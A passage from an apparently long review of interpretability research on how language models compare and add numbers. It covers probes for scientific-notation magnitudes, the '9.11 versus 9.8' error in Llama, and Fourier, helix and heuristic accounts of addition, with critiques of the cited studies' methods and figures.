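A classifier can also succeed by comparing the numbers itself, if information about both reaches the end of the question. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen represents two magnitudes along separate directions before its neurons compare them. A linear classifier could get the answer from that earlier state by giving one direction a positive weight and the other a negative weight.

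The test pairs make this easier. Yuchi and colleagues generated them separately for each length, so both numbers in a pair apparently had the same number of digits. If so, the exponent never matters, and comparing 57 with 58 is enough to compare 5.7 × 10² with 580. If the first digits were spread evenly from 1 to 9, a rule that compared only those digits, and guessed when they matched, would score

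8/9 + 1/18 ≈ .944

OLMo-2's classifier scored slightly less than this and Llama-3.1's slightly more. Using the second digit as well would raise the score to about .994, better than any of the classifiers. So the classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that a model can put two notations on a common scale. The shortcut also makes the models' own errors more surprising, since it was available to them too.

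Pairs of numbers with different lengths would rule out the shortcut. For example, changing 5.7 × 10² to 5.7 × 10³ keeps the leading digits the same but makes the number larger than 580.

Yuchi and colleagues do have an argument that some models make the comparison themselves. They trained other probes to predict the size of each number, or the logarithm of the ratio between the two. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than either kind of probe, so they presume that these models carry out the comparison. But a classifier could have this advantage if the state merely contained the digits of both numbers. For three-digit numbers, the larger number is given by the sign of

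100(a₁ − b₁) + 10(a₂ − b₂) + (a₃ − b₃)

where a₁ to a₃ and b₁ to b₃ are the digits. This is a weighted sum, which a linear classifier can compute exactly. The logarithm of the ratio isn't a weighted sum of digits, so a linear probe trained to predict it would do worse on the same state.

### Magnitude in each notation

The probes for the size of each number are better evidence against the original attribution, because accurate predictions of size depend on the exponent or the number's length. These probes predict log₂ of a number from the hidden state at its last token. In Mistral, the best probe had a median error of about 2.3 per cent on the synthetic questions. This precision requires more than the exponent, since a probe that used only the exponent would typically be wrong by more than 50 per cent on numbers in scientific notation.

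The median error rose from 2.3 per cent to 19 per cent on numbers in real scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the lower figure to probes that had overfitted to very specific prompt formats. When they used the predicted sizes to compare numbers within about 15 per cent of each other, accuracy fell to chance. This is worse than a median error of 2.3 per cent would suggest, though that figure is for Mistral alone and a median can hide some large errors. In any case, these probes can't show that a model knows 580 is larger than 5.7 × 10².

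They also don't show that the two notations share a representation. One probe trained on both worked very well, but a probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of .56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of .34 on decimals. Suppose the model stores the size m of a decimal as m·v and the size of a number in scientific notation as m·u, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. A probe with weights u + v gives the right size for both:

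(u + v)·(m v) = m and (u + v)·(m u) = m

But a probe that learned only v gives 0 for every number in scientific notation. We'd therefore expect two separate codes to produce good joint performance with poor transfer. A shared code could produce the same result, because a probe trained on one notation may rely on features specific to that notation. Yuchi and colleagues make this point when they describe the single-notation probes as underdetermined.

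These results weaken the claim that the models have no information about how big the numbers are. No one has tested whether the models use that information when they answer.

### Early layers and fine-tuning

Yuchi and colleagues offer two reasons to think that the probes found something relevant to the answers. One is that, across the seven models, the average accuracy of probes in the first three layers correlates with the accuracy of the answers. They suggest that representations in later layers come too late for the model to use. But seven models is a small sample, and the scores of Llama-2 and Mistral mostly reflect a preference for one position. Classifier accuracy in the first table is a weaker predictor of answer accuracy, with a correlation of only about .45. Llama-2, for example, has the second-best classifier but the second-worst answers.

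The other reason comes from fine-tuning. Besides ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, they trained each model with an additional term:

loss = answer loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

The extra term rewards the model for making the comparison easy to read from a layer about 90 per cent of the way through the network. It raised average accuracy from 91.6 to 94.8 per cent. It removed more than two thirds of the remaining errors in Mistral and the two Qwen-based models, but Llama-2 answered only two more of the 1,600 questions correctly, and Llama-3.1 answered ten fewer.

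Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better knowledge causes better answers. But the classifier loss, like the answer loss, trains the model on which number is larger, and it is applied close to the output. It may therefore help by giving the model extra training on the answer, without improving how the model represents either number. Adding a loss for the sizes of the numbers didn't help, which Yuchi and colleagues attribute to the size probes already being very accurate.

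More fundamentally, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the improved model is no longer the one that failed, and the change can affect several steps at once. Fine-tuning could improve the representation of 5.7 × 10², create a new way of using that representation to produce the answer, or just stop the model from copying positions. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't alter any representations while a model was answering.

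Patching hidden states between the original and fine-tuned models could show what training changed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this for judgements about whether negated statements were true. Probes could read the truth with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models answered badly until further training improved their answers. By the middle layers, this improvement transferred through the hidden states after the statement. In earlier layers, the states for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined. For numbers, a researcher could copy the fine-tuned model's states at the two numerals into the original model. If the answers improved, this would suggest that training had changed how the model represents the numbers. Training would instead have changed how the model uses those representations if only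 the states after the numerals helped.

### The missing patching experiment

To find out whether the original model uses magnitude, researchers would have to patch it while it answers. They could use one prompt comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580 and another comparing 5.7 × 10³ with 580. They would find a subspace for the magnitude of the first number, then copy only that part from the second prompt into the first. The model's preference should move towards the first number if it compares magnitudes, and stay the same if it compares only leading digits. To test whether the two notations share a code, researchers could instead copy the magnitude from 5,700 written in ordinary digits.

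If a model picks the second number whatever the question, its answer may not change even when the patch works. The researchers should therefore measure the shift in s, or start with a prompt that removes the position bias. A failed patch near the top of the network would also be hard to interpret. The best probes for scientific notation are there, but Cacioli found that steering in a late layer with clear magnitude geometry had little effect on comparisons.

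Steering along the classifier's direction would be simpler, but it wouldn't show whether the unmodified model uses that direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha note this limitation in their own experiment, in which they pushed Pythia-1.4B towards a probe's answer whenever the model gave a different one. Accuracy on their memory task rose from 32 to 75 per cent.

No later study appears to have run the patching experiment on mixed notation. The closest is *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, which reports patching evidence that models keep numbers and units separate.

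If models treat an exponent like a unit, they may compare 5.7 with 580 and separately give some weight to the 10². Comparing the numbers without the power of ten favours the one written in full, unless both have only one digit before the decimal point. If this idea is right, models should wrongly choose 580 over 6.1 × 10² more often than they wrongly choose 5.7 × 10² over 580. Yuchi and colleagues have already collected answers that could test this.

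## Answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

In July 2024 the singer Sun Nan beat Chanté Moore in an online vote by 13.8 per cent to 13.11, and some Chinese internet users joked that 13.11 was the larger number. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reports that the chatbots Kimi and Baixiaoying then got this kind of comparison wrong. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, Kimi and Doubao made the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.9.

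Current models get the original question right. In Opper's 2026 poll, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all answered no. This is only one question, and it is famous enough that it may have been in their training data. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still lists the error as a frequent failure of state-of-the-art models, which looks out of date for this pair. The internal studies examine an older, smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

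### What each explanation predicts

People have explained the error in several ways. A model might compare the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 11 is larger than 8. It might take the numerals for something other than decimals. *9.9 vs 9.11* (Liang, 2025) points out that version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and that verse 9:11 of a book of the Bible comes after verse 9:9. The numerals could also be dates, with 9.11 as 11 September and 9.8 as 8 September. Or the model might have no sense of decimal size at all.

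The table shows the answers these explanations predict, assuming a model treats a numeral as an ordinary decimal when the numeral can't be a date or when a unit such as kg rules out the other readings.

| Explanation | 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.8 and 9.45 | 9.8 kg and 9.11 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers after the point | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.80 | 9.45 (wrong) | 9.11 kg (wrong) |
| Versions or Bible verses | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.80 | 9.45 (wrong) | 9.8 kg |
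| Dates | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.80 | 9.8 | 9.8 kg |
| No decimal magnitude | guess | guess | guess | guess |

Version numbers and whole numbers are ordered the same way, so only a change of context can separate the first two rows. According to TechNode, ChatGPT and Kimi gave the right answer once users added the context "in terms of numerical value". This fits a misreading of the numerals better than a missing concept of decimal magnitude. But a follow-up also hints that the first answer was wrong, and with only two options, that hint is enough to identify the right one.

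Liang's comparison is cleaner because it uses separate prompts that differ in one word. In July 2025, all the models Liang tried chose 9.9 when asked which was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose 9.9, which is wrong for versions and the opposite of the mistake models had made with decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but gave an explanation that confused versions with decimals.

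Schoolteachers have a better test than this single comparison, the Decimal Comparison Test. *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013) describes how it uses 24 pairs to tell apart pupils who think longer decimals are larger, pupils who think shorter ones are larger, and apparent experts. Comparing only 9.8 and 9.11 can't separate the last two groups, because both would answer correctly.

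### Llama's answers in three formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, using three prompt formats. The model gave the wrong answer in its official chat template and in a question-and-answer format that began with "Q:" and ended with "A:". It gave the right answer in a plain format that ended with "Answer:".

Sandoval reports an error rate of 100 per cent for the Q&A format and 0 per cent for the plain one, from 1,000 runs each. However, the runs used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so all 1,000 runs of a prompt should give the same answer and amount to one observation per format. Sandoval also gives the error rate for the chat template as 95 per cent in one place and 100 in another, and presents the Q&A prompt in an appendix as the format that works.

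Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Plain format | Q&A format | Q&A format after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | – |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | – |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | – |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | wrong |

The popular explanations fit poorly with Llama's three right answers in the Q&A format. If Llama compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should have chosen 8.12, 7.85 and 3.25. It should have made the same three errors if it read the numerals as version numbers, and two of them if it read them as dates. An association specific to 9.11, such as the September 11 attacks, could explain why Llama fails on 9.11 and not on 8.12, but it wouldn't explain the failure on 10.11.

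The right answers also don't show that Llama compares decimals properly. In all five pairs the larger number is the shorter one, so a model following the rule "shorter is larger" would get every pair right. It would fail on a test pair such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger.

### The tokenisation explanation

*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the error largely to tokenisation. Ni describes how this might work, adding a cause to the whole-number explanation: 9.11 often becomes the tokens 9, point and 11, while 9.9 becomes 9, point and 9, and the model compares the last tokens, 11 and 9.

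Tokenisation can't fully explain Llama's error. The plain and Q&A prompts contain the same number tokens, but Llama answers them differently. The numerals 8.7 and 8.12 also split in the same way as 9.8 and 9.11, yet Llama compared them correctly in the same format where it got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong. Tokenisation might still make the error possible by presenting 11 as one unit, while the rest of the prompt determines whether the error occurs.

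Comparing model families could show how much tokenisation contributes to this error. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Gemma among the families that, unlike Llama 3, split numbers into single digits. For Gemma, the first token after the point is therefore 1 in 9.11 and 8 in 9.8, and comparing those two tokens gives the right answer.

Sandoval reports error rates of 85 and 80 per cent for two Gemma base models, and 10 and 5 per cent for the same models after instruction training. These figures are unreliable, because Sandoval ran each model ten times, and ten runs can't produce a rate of 85 or 5 per cent. If they were reliable, they would be strong evidence against tokenisation as the main cause, since instruction training doesn't change how the models split numbers.

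Sandoval started from Levy and Geva's finding that models encode numbers digit by digit. Their experiments used whole numbers, so they don't show how a model encodes the 11 in 9.11.

### Neurons labelled for Bible verses

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released Monitor, a tool that finds neurons active during an answer, groups them by their automatically written labels, and lets the user strengthen or suppress each group. When Llama compared 9.8 with 9.11, Monitor found clusters of neurons whose labels referred to the September 11 attacks, gravity (falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared) and Bible verses.

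Transluce reported that accuracy on such comparisons rose by 21 percentage points when it switched off the Bible-verse neurons. Sandoval describes the result as a 21 per cent fall in the error rate after Transluce suppressed both the Bible and the September 11 neurons. The two figures aren't equivalent, because if Llama started with an error rate of 50 per cent, a 21-point gain in accuracy would lower it to 29 per cent, while a relative fall of 21 per cent would lower it to 39.5 per cent.

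On either description, the neurons contribute to the error. This would be a case of interference, in which unrelated associations disturb a comparison. But the result doesn't show why the model prefers 9.11. Suppose the wrong answer's logit is 0.5 higher than the right answer's. Removing any group of neurons that adds 0.6 to this gap will correct the answer, even if the group has little to do with whatever else produced the gap.

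If the neurons make Llama treat 9.11 as a verse, removing them should also make it worse at identifying which of two verses comes later. Removing them should have little effect on how it compares 9.8 and 9.3, which are in the same order as decimals and as verses. Removing the same number of equally active neurons with unrelated labels should improve its comparison of 9.11 and 9.8 much less.

The interpretation also depends on the neuron labels, which Transluce produced for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). A language model read the excerpts that most activated each neuron and proposed descriptions. A second model, the simulator, then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on new excerpts.

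For 100 random neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The scores are respectable, but a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation. With a simulator that Transluce hadn't trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

A neuron's label describes the texts on which it is most active, but the neuron may be only moderately active on 9.11. Choi and colleagues report that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on these weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible. Such a neuron might respond to any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them. Removing it could then reduce the error without showing that Llama had mistaken 9.11 for a verse.

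### Attention heads in layer 10

Sandoval tried to repair the answer by patching activations from the plain prompt into the Q&A prompt. Replacing the whole output of a layer produced gibberish. Replacing only the attention output in layer 10 produced the right answer in all 1,000 runs, while doing the same in layer 9 or 11 didn't work. The reverse patch, from the Q&A prompt into the plain one, caused the error. Together, these results are decent evidence that attention in layer 10 can switch the answer for this pair, though the 1,000 runs again amount to one observation.

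The patch repaired only one of the two pairs on which Llama made the error, but Sandoval describes it as successful on four pairs out of five. The repaired answer, 9.8, is also the first number in the prompt, so a patch that just made Llama more likely to output the first number would have counted as a repair. Swapping the two numbers in the prompt would have tested this.

The patch also misaligns the prompts. Sandoval matched them position by position from the start, but the "Q:" shifts every word after it. The patch therefore gives many words the attention output of a different word, and it doesn't reach the end of the longer prompt. This may have put the model in the kind of unnatural state that Grant and colleagues warn about.

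Sandoval then tested subsets of the layer's 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Patching any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads reportedly corrected the answer every time, patching only seven never did, and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. If this were true, the odd-numbered heads would be a good control, since patching as many of them had no effect.

The result is hard to believe, though. Heads are numbered largely arbitrarily, so there is no obvious reason why even and odd heads would learn different functions in training. The paper also contradicts itself. Its introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads, but one of its figures shows single even heads succeeding every time.

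The reported amount of testing is also hard to reconcile with the reported computing time. Each group of 16 heads has 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty subsets, so testing every subset of both groups 50 times would take about 6.6 million runs. Sandoval reports 4 to 5 hours of computing in total, which would mean more than 360 runs a second, with the model handling one prompt at a time.

Sandoval explains the threshold of eight heads using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to describe a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. A correct comparison supposedly needs five particular features, and each even head supplies two or three of them. This explanation can't work if one head is enough to activate a feature. Every set of eight heads would have to supply all five features, so at most seven of the 16 heads could lack any given one. A set of seven heads would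 then miss a feature only if it consisted of exactly the seven heads that lack it. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail, but Sandoval reports that they all do.

The names of these features, such as "magnitude comparator", are based on when they are active, and Sandoval acknowledges not having tested what each one does. A separate experiment on eight neurons that seemed to cause the error did include eight random neurons as a control, but steering the suspected neurons never corrected the answer.

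Sandoval also converted the hidden state after each layer into token probabilities and found that the formats diverged at layer 25, where "9" became the top prediction in the plain format, while "both" was more likely in the Q&A format. Sandoval treats the "9" as the start of the correct answer, 9.8, but 9.11 starts with the same token. The divergence therefore shows that Llama was about to name a number in the plain format, but not that it had settled on 9.8.

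### Choosing between the explanations

Neither study's internal evidence establishes which of the behavioural explanations is right. The Monitor result gives some support to the idea that associations with Bible verses contribute to the error, but it doesn't establish that Llama reads 9.11 as a verse. Sandoval's patch doesn't identify what the attention output carries, which could be the size of 11 as a whole number, a sign that the numerals are decimals, or just a preference for the first number. However, Llama's right answers on 8.12, 7.85 and 3.25 count against a general habit of comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers.

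A more specific patch could test that habit on the pair where Llama fails. A researcher would copy the hidden state at the final 2 in a prompt comparing 9.8 with 9.2 to the position of the 11 in a prompt comparing 9.8 with 9.11. Because 2 is smaller than 11 but 9.2 is larger than 9.11, Llama's preference for the second number should fall if it compares whole numbers and rise slightly if it compares decimals. Repeating the experiment with "kg" after each number would show whether the context changes which comparison Llama makes.

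## Correct two-digit sums and the question of an addition procedure

There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, so a model that answers 95 to 36 + 59 may have memorised the sum. If it also gets sums right that it has never seen, that suggests it has learned to add. Researchers who looked inside models have described how they add in three ways: as rotation on circles, as a large collection of narrow rules, and as two parallel paths, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit.

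### Rough size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

It is hard to be sure that a sum is new to a model, because nobody has a list of all the sums in its training text. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, controlled part of the training. They further trained GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and the model got 99.74 per cent of these right. If their data contained each pair in both orders, though, the model had usually been trained on the reverse of a test sum, such as 93 + 15 for 15 + 93.

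The researchers then converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93, which makes 108, some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The MLP in layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers.

Fourier analysis describes such patterns as a sum of waves. A wave of period 10 peaks at every tenth number, such as 98, 108 and 118, while a wave of period 520 has one broad peak over the whole range of answers. The prominent fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A slow wave doesn't have to peak exactly at 108, because the fast waves can distinguish 108 from nearby numbers. In this example, the five strongest waves were enough to give the right answer. A *Fourier feature* is the part of a hidden state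 that carries one such wave, which amounts to a position on a circle.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model relied on these waves by removing either the slow ones or the fast ones, with the boundary at a period of about 10.4. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed from | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
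| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The mistakes are more informative than the accuracy. Removing the slow waves from the model's MLPs led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Removing the fast waves from attention led to answers that were off by less than 6. The explanation predicts both kinds of mistake, and a general loss of ability would not have produced them.

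Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network from random starting weights, on the sums alone. The test pairs were new to this version, except for any that reversed a training pair, and it still got 94.44 per cent right. But it had no Fourier features and often made off-by-one errors. A network can therefore be highly accurate on unseen pairs using only a fairly precise estimate of size.

The Fourier features seem to be learned from ordinary text. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95 per cent accuracy on addition when trained from scratch. With fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

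### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without giving them extra training. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. The researchers proposed that each model represents a number a as

h(a) = C·B(a)

where B(a) is a column of nine values:

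a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

Nine values represent the number a. The first gives its position on a line, and the other eight give its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted to each model, turns the nine values into a hidden state. As a grows, the hidden state moves along the line while going round the circles, so its path is a kind of helix.

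To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore call this the "Clock" algorithm, like the one in the small networks that add modulo 59. For 36 + 59, it works like this:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
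| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum ends in 95 |

The circle of period 100 would be enough to determine the last two digits of a sum if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of period 10, so the circles with shorter periods can correct small errors. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which share a position on every circle.

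Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number states and got an R² of .997. But when they added numbers using only positions on this line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums below 100 right. GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent of them right.

The researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with a different first number, then replacing the hidden state at that number with the fitted helix for the original number. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real hidden state. A nine-value summary from principal component analysis raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no comparable effect. Removing the helix from the hidden states did about as much damage as removing the states entirely.

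This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix representation of numbers to add. But the helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about a number. The nine-value summary did better than the helix on three other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answers. At some layers, the nine-value helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the hidden state at the end of the prompt better than a 27-value summary of that state did.

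The missing piece is the rotation itself. Adding two angles requires a calculation such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but the researchers could not isolate any such multiplication in the model. Other calculations could produce the same helix. The midpoint between 36 and 59 on the circle of period 100 lies in the direction of 171 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 342. The "Pizza" networks described earlier start from midpoints in this way. GPT-J clearly turns two helices into a third, but "Clock" is still a hypothesis about how it does so.

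The Clock account also explains Llama-3.1-8B least well, although Llama is the best of the models at addition. Llama represents the input numbers on a helix that affects its answers, but the helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the end of the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a very different description by looking at individual neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, using all four basic operations and numbers up to 300. Their main results are for Llama-3-8B.

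They first used patching to find the circuit, which for addition needs only six attention heads and the MLPs. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit kept 97 per cent of the full model's score on addition and 96 per cent on average over the four operations. The score is the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit, measured only on questions that the model had answered correctly, so the 96 per cent is not the share of all Llama's answers that the circuit explains.

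About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late MLPs were enough for the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and found that many followed simple rules. Some neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the result, falls within a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, particular digits or two equal numbers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

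One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. This helps the model answer 158 to 226 − 68, but it also raises the scores of 157 and 159. The right answer scores highest because different neurons raise its score based on different properties. For 36 + 59, suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 90 to 100, another those of odd numbers, and a third those of multiples of 5. Each raises the scores of many wrong answers, but 95 is the only number whose score all three raise.

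Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and tested it by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on questions to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other questions. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that applied to a question lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero.

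These tests support the claim that many neurons each contribute a little. The names of the rules are less certain. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the questions that most activated the neuron. For a rule such as "the first number is even", a neuron that responded at random would score about 50 per cent. The threshold is much harder to reach by chance for narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

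"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a set of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers. Training records for Pythia suggest that the heuristics aren't a late addition to some other method, because the same kind of neuron already mattered when the model first became good at arithmetic.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* introduces their method, which replaces a model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. Researchers can then draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, which shows how the features of this replacement model influence one another and the answer.

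In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works with rough sizes and another with exact last digits. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The researchers compare the combination feature to an entry in a lookup table.

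The two paths together determine the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95. The rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 99 would still lead to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. No step resembles carrying the 1 from 6 + 9, although Claude described carrying the 1 when asked how it got the answer.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model has to supply the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

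This is a convincing test of the last-digit path, and it suggests that the path does more than complete familiar sums. But the account is based on a few worked examples in a replacement model that only approximates Claude. It gives no figure for the share of Claude's sums that the two paths explain, so it can't be compared directly with the results for GPT-J or Llama.

### One mechanism at different levels

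Both research groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the Clock and the bag of heuristics are descriptions of the same models. Either one description is wrong or both describe the same computation.

Much of the evidence favours the second possibility. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons rise and fall in waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Suppose that a neuron receives the input

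cos(2π(s − 5)/10)

where s is the sum. The input is 1 when s ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.9, it follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". In the same way, a wave of period 100 that peaks at 95 is above 0.95 only for sums from 90 to 100 and from 190 to 200. A neuron that responds at this level looks like a range rule. The heuristics could therefore be slices of the waves.

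The two studies also agree on where the sum appears. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J builds it in layers 14 to 18, and Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer with a linear probe from layer 17 onwards. Claude's rough path and last-digit path resemble the slow and fast waves in GPT-2-XL, respectively.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of the explanation, because many other features and rules contribute. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue more generally that language models' outputs come from parallel mechanisms, and that often none of these is indispensable. The helix in GPT-J does appear to be indispensable, but it represents the input numbers, on which all the mechanisms depend.

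The accounts disagree about how the two numbers combine. A model that adds by rotation treats 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 the same way, while one that uses a lookup table has learned them separately and could get one right and the other wrong. A researcher could look for a small set of neurons whose removal spoils sums like 36 + 59, then check whether the model still gets 37 + 58 right. If it does, the model has separate entries. If removing every set tried spoils both sums, the model probably combines the digits by a shared rule.

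The Claude experiment suggests separate table entries, since there is a distinct feature for 6 + 9. But the replacement model represents activity with a few features at a time, which could split a smooth circular representation into pieces that look like table entries. None of the studies ran a test that distinguishes between these two possibilities.

### Answers that are wrong by ten

A model that gets the last digit right but the rough size wrong should miss by a multiple of 10. GPT-J usually fails this way. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, 45.7 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high.

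Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in five models. With four solved examples in the prompt, the errors that were multiples of 10 made up 93 per cent of the total for GPT-J, 73 per cent for Phi-2 (a model with 2.7 billion parameters), 87 per cent for PaLM-2, and 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues couldn't examine the internals of PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they inferred from the errors that Fourier features probably play a critical role in those models too.

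That inference is weak. A pupil who adds in columns and forgets to carry is also off by 10, and so is a model that stores each digit separately and gets the tens digit wrong. Levy and Geva attributed very similar errors to storing digits separately.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested one of these alternatives in GPT-J. A forgotten carry is possible only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. If forgotten carries caused the answers that were 10 too low, all of these answers should come from such sums. But such sums weren't significantly more common among these answers than among the other errors. The figures in the paper imply more than 440 answers that were 10 too low, so the test should easily have detected forgotten carries if they were the main cause.

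Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the readout. GPT-J's final scores peak at every tenth number, so 85 and 105 are the main alternatives to 95. The scores also tend to decline as the numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

The bag-of-heuristics account explains wrong answers less well. It predicts that a model will fail when few neurons support the right answer or when they support it weakly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers and found that the questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. Total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the questions it got wrong. The account also doesn't explain in general why a model gives one wrong answer rather than another, whereas the wave account explains why the wrong answer is so often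 off by 10.

### Accurate internal results and wrong answers

If a model adds by building an internal code for the sum, the precision of that code should help predict whether the answer is right. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested this with a new probe, which assumes that a number's code is made of sine waves and learns the frequency, height and starting point of each. The researchers trained it to find the correct result of a calculation in the hidden states of models such as Llama-3.2-3B.

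The table shows how often the model was right, and how often a probe in at least one layer found the correct result.

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 100% | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Probe succeeds when model is right | 98.6% | 99.97% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Probe succeeds when model is wrong | – | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |

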